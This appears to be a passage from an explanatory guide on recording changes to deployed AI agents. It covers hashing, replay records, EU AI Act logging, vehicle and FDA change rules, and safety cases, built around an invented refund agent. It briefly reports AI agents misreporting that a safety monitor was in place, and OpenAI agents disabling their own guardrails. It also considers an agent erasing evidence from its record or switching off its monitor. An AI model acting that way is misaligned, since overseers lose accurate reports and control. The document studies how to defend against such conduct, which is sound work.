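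A routing change meets the test for inclusion in the record even if every component stays the same. On 29 August 2025, Anthropic redistributed its traffic without altering any model, but more users received answers from the wrong servers.

| Part | What a change can alter | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Outputs | Hash of the files and the number format, or the supplier's version name for a rented model |
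| Adapters | Outputs | Hash, the name that requests use, and the declared layout |
| Inference software | Outputs | Version, plugins, GPU type, batch settings, and any cache kept through the swap |
| Harness code | Outputs, permissions and measurement | Hashes of the source files and any state transformer |
| Prompts | Outputs | The complete text that the harness places before the user's message |
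| Tools and their descriptions | Outputs and permissions | Separate hashes for code and description, or a remote tool's address and description |
| Skills | Outputs and permissions | Hash of every file, and the plugins that the skill attaches |
| Memory | Outputs | Hash of each saved copy, and the rules for writing and deleting memories |
| Settings | Outputs and permissions | Old and new values, including defaults and approvals that users have given |
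| Monitors | Permissions and measurement | Model version, threshold, and the actions covered |
| Evaluators | Measurement | Test tasks, grading instructions, and the grading model or reviewer |

Harness code can affect all three because it also keeps the logs that people use to measure the system.

### Memory, skills and remote tools

An agent that writes to its memory on every turn needs an entry in the record for every turn. At 5,000 turns a day, nobody could read them all. Software can write the entries, giving the memory's hash before and after each turn, while the operator saves a full copy of the memory at intervals. People then need to read only the entries for unusual events, such as a bulk import, a manual edit or a new rule about what the agent remembers.

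Saved copies also help locate a sudden change. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested became much less safe after about 60 of its 100 conversations. An operator who had saved a copy after each conversation could load the 50th into an otherwise identical agent and test it, then the 75th, and keep halving the range. This would find the conversation responsible in about seven rounds of testing, provided the agent stayed unsafe once it had changed. It would not work for a gradual decline, because no single conversation would be responsible.

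*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's rules and behaviours in the log itself, so that any change the agent makes to them is automatically logged. An operator could then replay a run as it was before the change and see where the later behaviour diverges. The paper presents this as a consequence of its design and does not test it.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) avoids part of the problem by keeping a skill's content unchanged for the rest of the session once the agent has loaded it. If the agent tries to edit the skill, a person must approve or refuse the edit, and in either case the log records the decision and the hashes from before and after. An approved edit becomes a new skill that must pass verification before the next session. The agent therefore can't use what it has just learned straight away, as it can in Claude Code.

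Remote tools are harder to record because the operator cannot hash code on a supplier's machine, so the record can contain only what the operator observed. At the start of each session, the harness can hash the list of tools and their descriptions, then send each tool a few fixed, read-only requests. For a tool that returns live data, such as the weather, the harness should compare the form of the replies instead of their content.

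Suppose a tool's replies match on Monday at 14:00 but not on Tuesday at 14:00. The entry should give both times and list the author of the change and the reason for it as unknown. Any work the agent did between those times may have used either version. Hourly checks would reduce the uncertain period from a day to an hour. The same kind of entry works for a rented model whose answers suddenly change while its name stays the same.

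### A complete entry

An entry should give the change, the code's hashes before and after, the time, the author, the reason and the approval. It should also list the stored state that carried over, the tests rerun, the earlier results now in doubt, and the version to restore if something goes wrong. The invented example below continues the case of the agent with a $100 spending limit, whose new harness counts in cents. Real hashes are longer.

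| Field | Entry 148 |
|---|---|
| What changed | Payments module of the harness: spending totals are now in cents instead of dollars |
| Hash before | 7e02 a9f1 |
| Hash after | b85d 330c |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:12 to 09:15 UTC, on all four servers |
| Author | The agent wrote the patch, and the deployment service installed it |
| Reason | The old code rounded each payment to the nearest dollar, so payments under 50 cents did not count towards the limit |
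| Approval | Payments engineer on duty, 13 September, after reading the patch and test results |
| State carried over | A state transformer (hash 40aa 91e7) multiplied 36 customers' spending totals by 100; memories and open conversations stayed the same |
| Tests rerun | Protected cases: 40 of 40 passed. Spending limit with the swap between payments: passed. Refusal tests: not rerun |
| Earlier results now in doubt | Task-success and refusal rates from 3 August, because the model now reads its remaining budget in cents |
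| Rollback target | Harness 7e02 a9f1, with a transformer that divides totals by 100 and rounds up |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 147: 91c4 07bd |

The field for stored state would help a reviewer catch the earlier fault, in which the agent could spend $179.20. If the entry described the totals as unchanged while the code switched to cents, the two statements would conflict. The rollback also needs a transformer to convert the totals back to dollars. If the operator restored only the old code, it would read 8,000 cents as $8,000 and block every payment. Rounding the totals up means that any error leaves the agent with slightly less to spend. A rollback cannot reverse payments the agent has already made.

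Deciding which results are in doubt takes the most judgement. This patch to a payments module changed the text that the model reads, so it could affect refusals even though the two seem unrelated. A cautious operator can start by listing every earlier result as in doubt, then remove one only with a written reason. If later tests settle the matter, the operator should add a new entry that refers to number 148 and leave the original unchanged.

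### Taint flags in the Linux kernel

Linux keeps a much shorter record of events that might matter in a later investigation. *Tainted kernels*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, lists 20 flags. Each flag has its own power of two, and the kernel adds the values of the flags that are set into a single number. A value of 4,609 (1 + 512 + 4,096) means that someone loaded a proprietary module, the kernel issued a warning, and someone loaded a module built outside the kernel project. A live patch, which changes the kernel's code while it runs, sets flag K, which would add 32,768 and bring the total to 37,377.

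A flag stays set even if the operator reverses whatever caused it. Removing a proprietary module, for example, does not undo what it did while loaded. Running a tainted kernel is usually harmless, but developers often ignore bug reports from one because whatever set the flag may have caused the bug. Running one of the kernel's own tests also sets a flag.

The number takes almost no space, but it omits most of what an investigator would want. The K flag shows that a kernel has been live-patched, but not how many patches it has or which ones. An AI operator could put a similar number at the top of the integrity record, with one flag for each part of the system that has changed since the baseline. Restarting a Linux machine clears its flags, but only a new evaluation should clear an AI system's flags, because memories and other stored state can survive a restart.

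### Software updates in vehicles

Vehicle makers already have to connect each software update to earlier test results. Before a new type of vehicle goes on sale, an authority or its technical service tests a representative example and approves the type. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for changing the software afterwards (UN, 2021).

The regulation describes an identifier called the RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number), where X is the number of another UN regulation. It represents the software relevant to approval under that regulation. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer must keep a register of all relevant software before and after an update, including versions and data such as hashes. For every update, it must also record the purpose, the systems that the update may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

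The manufacturer also has to assess whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". This requirement resembles the entry's field for results in doubt, and the sample entry follows the regulation in describing the configuration before and after the change.

The RXSWIN changes only when new software leads to an extended or new approval. Two vehicles can therefore have the same RXSWIN but different software, so an inspector needs the register to know exactly what is installed. An AI operator who copied this scheme would need an identifier for the last evaluation and a separate hash for the current version. It is also harder to decide which changes to an AI system are minor. A carmaker can often trace which functions a patch affects, but one sentence in a system prompt may affect every answer.

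How much manufacturers must report is still under discussion. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, one document on the regulation's amendments proposes to stop requiring manufacturers to declare the software version each time it changes.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include recruitment, which is Zara's job. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

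The logs must help identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. If the provider planned for an agent to learn from its users, the resulting changes could fall outside this definition. Those changes would still pass the inclusion test, because planned changes can also make an evaluation inaccurate.

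Article 12 does not specify what a log should contain when somebody changes the system. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. A provider could therefore log every request and still be unable to show which prompt was in use.

Version numbers may not be enough either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions fall short for high-risk work shared by people and AI. It contends that many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that did not work. This is the paper's reading of a law that specifies little about what logs must contain, but it supports recording what an approver looked at as well as the approver's name. Otherwise, an entry marked "approved"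 would not show whether the approver read the whole patch or only clicked a button.

### What it takes to replay a run

A history of changes can show which version was in use when an agent did something harmful. To find out whether that version caused the harm, the operator may need to repeat the run. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a record that makes this possible. It has three parts:

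- The contract, C, states whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which policy applies and how long the permission lasts.
- The event stream, T, contains a signed entry for each step, with the decision to allow or deny an action, hashes of the inputs and of any resulting change, and the hash of the previous event.
- The replay context, R, contains the planner's version (the planner is the part that proposes actions), hashes of the model, policy and memory, the format of each tool, software dependencies, random seeds, and copies of outside data that the agent received.

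Suppose an agent looks up two weeks of prices for a share. The price service may return something else next month, so the record has to include the original response for anyone to be able to replay the run. During a replay, the software reads this copy instead of calling the service.

A validator first checks that the record is properly formed. It then accepts the record only if all five of these conditions hold:

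- A valid contract authorised the run.
- A gateway approved each action that had an effect.
- No recorded effect followed from a denied action.
- The hashes and signatures are intact.
- The replay context matches the hash stored with each event.

Rhodes and Kang proved a limit on the chance that an attacker could get the validator to accept a record that misrepresents the run. If nobody breaks the signatures or hashes, the chance is at most

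ε<sub>tc</sub> + ε<sub>dep</sub> + ε<sub>clock</sub>.

These are the probabilities that an action goes unrecorded, that the run uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock goes backwards. If each were one in 1,000, the limit would be three in 1,000, and stronger cryptography would not lower it.

The validator cannot detect undeclared inputs from the record alone. If the harness reads a setting that nobody listed, the record can pass every check and the replay can still produce a different result, so the complete baseline has to be known before recording starts.

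The proof of exact replay also assumes that the software gives the same result for the same inputs, but most model servers don't. An operator can store the model's answers and feed them back to the harness, but this would test only the harness. Testing the model would require deterministic inference software or many repeated runs. The replay context specifies only one version of the model and one of the planner, so an operator who replaces either during a run should close the record and start another.

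A valid record does not show that an action was wise. If the contract permits a harmful action, the agent can take it and the validator will accept the record.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the record can remove evidence of its own changes, including any change that gave it access to the record. It may also record something false by mistake. The OpenAI agent that left a safety monitor missing reported that the monitor was in place, so a record based on that report would have been wrong.

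In the design by Rhodes and Kang, the planner has no access to the recorder's signing key. Only one component, the effector, has the credentials to make lasting changes, and it must wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before making one. A planner that tries to avoid the recorder therefore cannot make a lasting change unless the credentials leak.

An operator can protect the integrity record in the same way by letting only a deployment service write to the weights, harness and prompts. The recorder should compute the hashes and set the time itself. The agent can supply the reason for a change, but readers should treat that reason as a claim.

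Someone who controls the recorder's key can get around hash chaining by altering an old entry and recomputing every later hash and signature. If the operator sends the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour, a rewritten history will conflict with the outside copy. This also gives customers some protection against an operator who wants to hide a change.

If the recorder fails, new changes should wait until it works again, but shutting the system down should not have to. Restoring a version that the operator already trusts may not have to wait either, as long as somebody records it afterwards.

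### Failed and rolled-back changes

An integrity record should include changes that are no longer in the system. A test result means less if many other versions failed before one passed, because the last one may have passed by luck. A record that contained only the successful proposal would make it look like the first attempt.

Restoring the old code does not reverse changes to stored data, so the entry for a rollback should list the data that the failed version wrote and record whether the operator reversed those changes. In MOSS, the supervisor can restore the last image known to work, but that image does not provide this information.

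The UN regulation requires a vehicle to be able to restore its previous software, or enter a safe state, after a failed or interrupted over-the-air update. If an update fails on an AI system spread over several servers, the record should list the servers that had already received it. Knight Capital had no record showing that its technician had missed a server.

Refused changes leave the system as it was, but they can show the operator what the agent is trying to do. An agent might, for example, ask five times to remove the approval step for a tool.

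### Storage, reading time and private data

Keeping such records appears to add little computing time. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, recording and checking added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run, which was a 66% increase for a single action that otherwise took 4.1 milliseconds but 4.4% for a batch of 50. A language model often takes seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the delay. The tests used a single machine and software from the researchers' company, so the delay could be longer in a large service.

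A typical run of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression. At 10,000 runs a day, that is about 330 megabytes a month. The paper is inconsistent about whether this includes the outside data needed for replay. Its storage table leaves that data out, and the accompanying text estimates that an agent reading long documents could need 10 to 100 times as much space. That would be about 3 to 33 gigabytes a month, which is still inexpensive to store.

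The prototype also rejected every altered record and every action that bypassed the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each type of attack. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this result follows from the design and does not show how the system would fare against an attacker who had stolen a key.

People's time is a tighter limit. The agents that Tayebati and colleagues tested proposed 2,306 rules, and reading each one for two minutes would take about 77 hours. An operator can make the record easier to use by keeping changes separate from the log of ordinary runs and labelling each run with the number of the latest change. Staff investigating a bad answer can then go directly to the version that produced it. The default view can show installed changes first, with automatic memory entries and rejected proposals available through search.

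Prompts, memories and stored tool responses may contain private data such as names, medical details or passwords, so a permanent record should hold only hashes of this material. The operator can keep the text in a separate store with restricted access and a deletion date. Deleting the text leaves the chain of hashes intact but makes it impossible to replay the run.

Someone can recover the text behind a hash if there are few possibilities to try. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, for example, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. To prevent this, the recorder can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store the value with the text, and delete both together. Passwords and API keys should stay out of both stores, since anyone who obtained them could use them.

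The UN regulation requires approval documents to remain available for at least ten years after a vehicle's production ends. An AI operator could keep the change entries and hashes for that long and delete the text of conversations after a few weeks. The operator could still tell an auditor which model handled a request months earlier, but could replay only the most recent runs.

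## Telling a working system from the verified one

An operator needs three checks to find out whether a running system is still the verified one. A health check shows whether the system responds, and hashes show whether the measured parts of its software are the same. To compare behaviour, the operator has to run the evaluation's tasks again.

Sometimes the answer is "unknown", most often because the operator rents the model and cannot hash it. An unknown does not count as a yes, even if the answers to the other questions are good.

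| Responds? | Same hashes? | Same behaviour? | What the operator can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Unknown | The service is down. If the hashes match, the cause is probably outside the measured files |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The measured files are the ones evaluated, and the repeated tests found no difference large enough for them to detect |
| Yes | Yes | No | The measured files are the ones evaluated, but the old results do not describe the service now |
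| Yes | No | Yes | A different version has passed the repeated tests |
| Yes | No | No | A different version behaves differently, and the old results do not describe it |
| Yes | Unknown | Yes | The service still does as well on these tests, whatever is behind it |

### When the hashes match but the behaviour differs

A matching hash is strong evidence that a file is unchanged, so an operator may dismiss a bad test result as noise. The result could also come from a change in a part that nobody hashed, such as the agent's memory or a remote tool. Somebody may have altered the program in memory after the machine hashed it. The server may be busier than it was during the evaluation, or the grader may have changed.

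A frozen copy of the baseline helps separate these causes. Suppose the agent scored 92% when the operator evaluated it and the live system now scores 84%. The operator gives the frozen copy the same tasks, with the same grader. If the copy scores 92%, the cause is something only the live system has, such as its accumulated memory or heavy traffic. If the copy also scores 84%, the cause is something both systems share. The operator can then use today's grader to rescore the stored answers from the original evaluation. If their score drops to 84%, the grader has changed. If it stays at 92%, the most likely cause is an outside service that both systems call.

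Until the operator finds the cause, "we are running the approved version" is true, but "our agent gets 92% of cases right" is not.

A system can also behave differently from its evaluation when nothing in it has changed, because people use it in ways the tests did not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways the existing evaluations had missed. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but not as a sequence, so a test that scored one action at a time would have passed them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

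### When the hashes differ but the tests still pass

Every successful update produces this combination, so it is easy to overlook. The operator can claim that a new version passed certain tests, but that is reassuring only if the tests cover what the change could affect. AFlow's revised workflow did better on programming exercises but lost most of its refusals, so an operator who repeated only the exercises would have called it an improvement.

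An operator who compiles the code can rule out some trivial mismatches by building both versions with the same tools and comparing the results. If the compiled programs are identical, the edit cannot affect what the program does, unless an agent also reads the source. This check does not work for a prompt, because every word is part of the model's input.

An honest report on an updated system therefore separates the results that the operator measured again from those it carried over.

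### A refund agent in a week of changes

In this invented example, an online shop's customer-service agent can refund up to $200 on an order without asking staff. The refund tool enforces this limit by adding up all the refunds on the order. The shop evaluated the agent in September and noted which parts each result depended on.

| September result | Parts it depends on |
|---|---|
| No order receives more than $200 without staff approval, whatever the model requests (proved) | Refund tool |
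| Correct decision on 368 of 400 refund requests | Model, prompt, agent's rules, refund tool's replies |
| Handed 194 of 200 difficult cases to staff | Model, prompt, agent's rules, refund tool's replies |
| Revealed no other customer's details in 300 attempts | Model, prompt, agent's rules, order-lookup tool |

On Monday, a manager who wants shorter waits adds an instruction to the prompt, "Settle each request in one conversation if you can." The proof of the refund limit still holds because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. The other three results are now in doubt. The shop repeats the handover test first, because the new instruction could make the model hand over fewer cases. The agent hands over 171 of the 200 cases, down from 194.

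The shop rolls back to the old prompt on Tuesday and skips the remaining tests of the new one, since it has already rejected that version. It also deletes the notes that the agent saved to its memory under the new prompt, and staff look through Monday's conversations for customers who should have reached a person.

On Wednesday, the supplier of the refund tool patches it to reply "pending" instead of "complete", because the payment company has stopped confirming refunds immediately. The shop can't avoid the patch for long, since the old version will stop working at the end of the month.

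The limit depends on the tool's code, so the shop repeats the proof. The new proof covers the case where the patch arrives between two refunds on the same order, and confirms that pending refunds count towards the $200 limit. The model reads the tool's replies, so the shop also repeats the refund and handover tests, using a test copy of the payment service. The agent gets 366 of 400 decisions right and hands over 193 of 200 cases, both within the usual variation between runs. When a refund is pending, the agent tells the customer the money is on its way. The privacy attempts never use the refund tool, so the shop carries that result over and records why. After these checks, the shop decides to continue.

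On Friday, a network fault loses a refund and the customer complains, so the agent writes itself a rule: "If a refund is not shown as complete, send it again." The harness replays 60 protected cases with the rule in force, and all pass.

However, the harness saved those cases and the tool's replies before Wednesday. Every refund in them comes back as "complete", so the replay never tested the rule with the patched tool. Because the rule can move money, the shop restricts the agent before the rule takes effect. Staff must approve any second refund on the same order until the shop finishes testing.

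The shop then makes 100 test refunds of $80 with each combination of tool and rule, and counts how many the agent tries to send more than once:

| | Old tool | Patched tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the rule | 0 | 0 |
| With the rule | 0 | 91 |

The patch and the rule cause harm only in combination. With both, the agent sees "pending", follows its rule and sends the $80 again. Without Friday's restriction, the customer would have received $160. The refund limit would have blocked only a third payment, which would have brought the total to $240. The proof of the limit is still correct, and the limit would have kept the loss below $200 an order, but the proof does not show that the shop owed the customer the money.

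The shop withdraws the rule. It cannot withdraw the patch instead, because the old tool is about to stop working. Without the rule, the agent is back to the combination the shop tested on Wednesday.

By Sunday, the agent responds normally, and every hash matches September's except those of the refund tool and the agent's memory. The shop has proved the limit again, repeated the refund and handover tests, and carried over the privacy result. It can claim to be running the September version with a patched refund tool, but it cannot claim that this is the agent it evaluated in September.

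### Finding a faulty combination among many changes

Three changes make only three pairs, but 20 changes make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, too many to test. Testing should start with the complete current version, since that is what customers use. If it fails, the operator can remove one change at a time, which takes at most 20 more rounds. In the shop's case, removing either the patch or the rule would have stopped the duplicate refunds, so the operator would have learned that the fault needed both.

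This method can miss a fault in one change that another change hides. The complete version passes, and the fault appears only when somebody rolls back the second change. A partial rollback can therefore create a version that nobody has tested, even though every part of it has passed before.

### Ending approval after any change

The shop decided how to handle each change as it came up. A regulator, or a company with hundreds of agents, needs to set a rule in advance for when a change ends a system's approval.

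The strictest policy ends approval when any part of the verified baseline changes. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict which changes matter. The patch and the agent's rule both looked harmless, but under this policy neither could have gone live until somebody had tested the whole system with it. A customer or inspector can also enforce the policy by comparing hashes, without having to understand the change.

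The rule delays repairs. If a full evaluation takes two days, the shop can keep the approved version running while it tests the next one, but customers get every repair two days late. The rule works worst for changes that an operator cannot postpone. The payment company changed its service on its own schedule, and the agent's memory changes with every conversation. The rule also gives operators a reason to put off security patches, or to define the baseline so narrowly that most changes fall outside it.

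The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a milder default. According to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer must generally apply again when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This avoids repeating the whole process for a trivial edit, but somebody has to judge whether a change "could significantly affect" safety, and they would have missed the shop's patch.

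### Approving a plan for changes in advance

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and install each change, including the results the change must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current edition of the FDA's guidance, from 2025, asks for the same three parts.

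A manufacturer that departs from its plan loses this protection. The 2024 edition gives the example of a retrained model that fails to meet its performance criteria. A device sold despite deviating from its plan would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", a legal status that allows the FDA to seize it or seek a court order.

Many manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the guidance, if the older device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application. This prevents a series of small permitted changes from lowering the standard for the next device.

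The best argument for such plans is that the manufacturer commits to the tests and pass marks before seeing the results, and can then improve its product without waiting for a regulator each time. The difficulty is that someone has to foresee the changes. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that a plan should contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify.

The shop could have written a plan that covered Wednesday's patch by letting the refund tool's replies change as long as the limit still holds and the agent passes the refund and handover tests. Rules that an agent will write itself are much harder to plan for. The shop could allow rules about wording and forbid any about payments, but a plan that tested the patch and Friday's rule separately would have allowed both.

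Self-modifying agents may also change the procedure that produces and accepts their updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a study in which the scores used to accept updates rose while independently measured correctness fell. The survey concludes that when the improvement procedure changes, the tests and safeguards for later updates also need reassessing. A change plan for such an agent should therefore lapse if the agent alters how it writes or tests its rules.

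The EU AI Act similarly excludes planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification. A company that makes such a modification to somebody else's high-risk system can become its provider, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. A provider has to assess the system against the Act's requirements, affix the CE mark and register the system before releasing it. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a recruitment agent such as Zara could.

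How large a modification has to be is still unclear. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE. The European Commission has published related draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, these treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions. Assessing modifications the same way would suit the shop's case, where the fault was in the combination.

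The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, as long as their design does not change significantly. The draft guidelines still give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*. The exemption spares operators from reworking old systems, but it also gives them a reason not to redesign one, even if the new design would be safer.

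### Approval that depends on a safety case

Approval can instead last as long as the reasons for it remain true. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out these reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A traditional safety case describes a system at a single point in time. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the idea of a dynamic safety case, which engineers keep up to date throughout the system's life. The paper also discusses UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which requires developers to track safety performance indicators and act on them. These indicators are measurements that can show when a claim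 in the safety case is no longer true.

For the refund agent, the shop could make approval depend on these conditions:

- No order receives more than $200 without staff approval.
- Fewer than one refund in 1,000 repeats an earlier one.
- The agent hands over at least 95% of the difficult cases in a weekly sample.
- The program that monitors refunds has reported within the last ten minutes.

The condition about the monitoring program is necessary because a monitor that has stopped working reports no violations. If approval lapsed only when the monitor reported a violation, an agent that switched off its monitor would keep its approval.

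This approach can catch a harmful effect whatever caused it, including a supplier's unannounced update or a change in what customers ask for. It would also have caught the duplicate refunds if the shop had skipped its tests and let Friday's rule take effect. At 500 small refunds a day, the agent would have sent about 19 duplicates in the first hour, far more than the condition allows.

But the shop would already have paid those 19 customers twice. An indicator that detects a harm afterwards can't replace testing beforehand if the harm must not happen even once. Somebody also has to think of each condition. Before Friday, the shop had little reason to include one about repeated refunds, and without it the agent would have stayed approved while paying customers twice.

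OpenAI has begun to apply the idea of safety cases to its own work. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also proposes an alert that would automatically pause an affected run. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases, since AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or reactors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover training but not deployment.

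OpenAI announced a stricter rule in October, after two of its agents had disabled safeguards. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, the company will automatically terminate any agent workload that has no safety case or doesn't meet the terms of a valid one. The rule treats missing evidence as a failure, much like the shop's condition about its monitoring program. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a new safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release, so approval also depends on how much access the model has. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own rules and don't show how well the rules work.

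Automatic termination makes more sense for an internal workload than for a public service. If the refund agent's approval lapsed, the shop could send all refunds to staff and let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries. Shutting the agent down completely would leave customers without help, even when the alarm was false.

An operator can also use different approval rules for different parts of one system. Any change to the refund tool should suspend approval until the proof succeeds again, because an error there costs money and the shop can easily repeat the proof. A plan agreed in advance suits prompt edits, because the handover and refund tests are ready to run. For a rented model that the shop cannot hash, approval has to depend on conditions that the shop can monitor. Even with separate approval rules, somebody has to test the complete system before a change goes live, because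 the duplicate refunds came from a tool and a written rule acting together.
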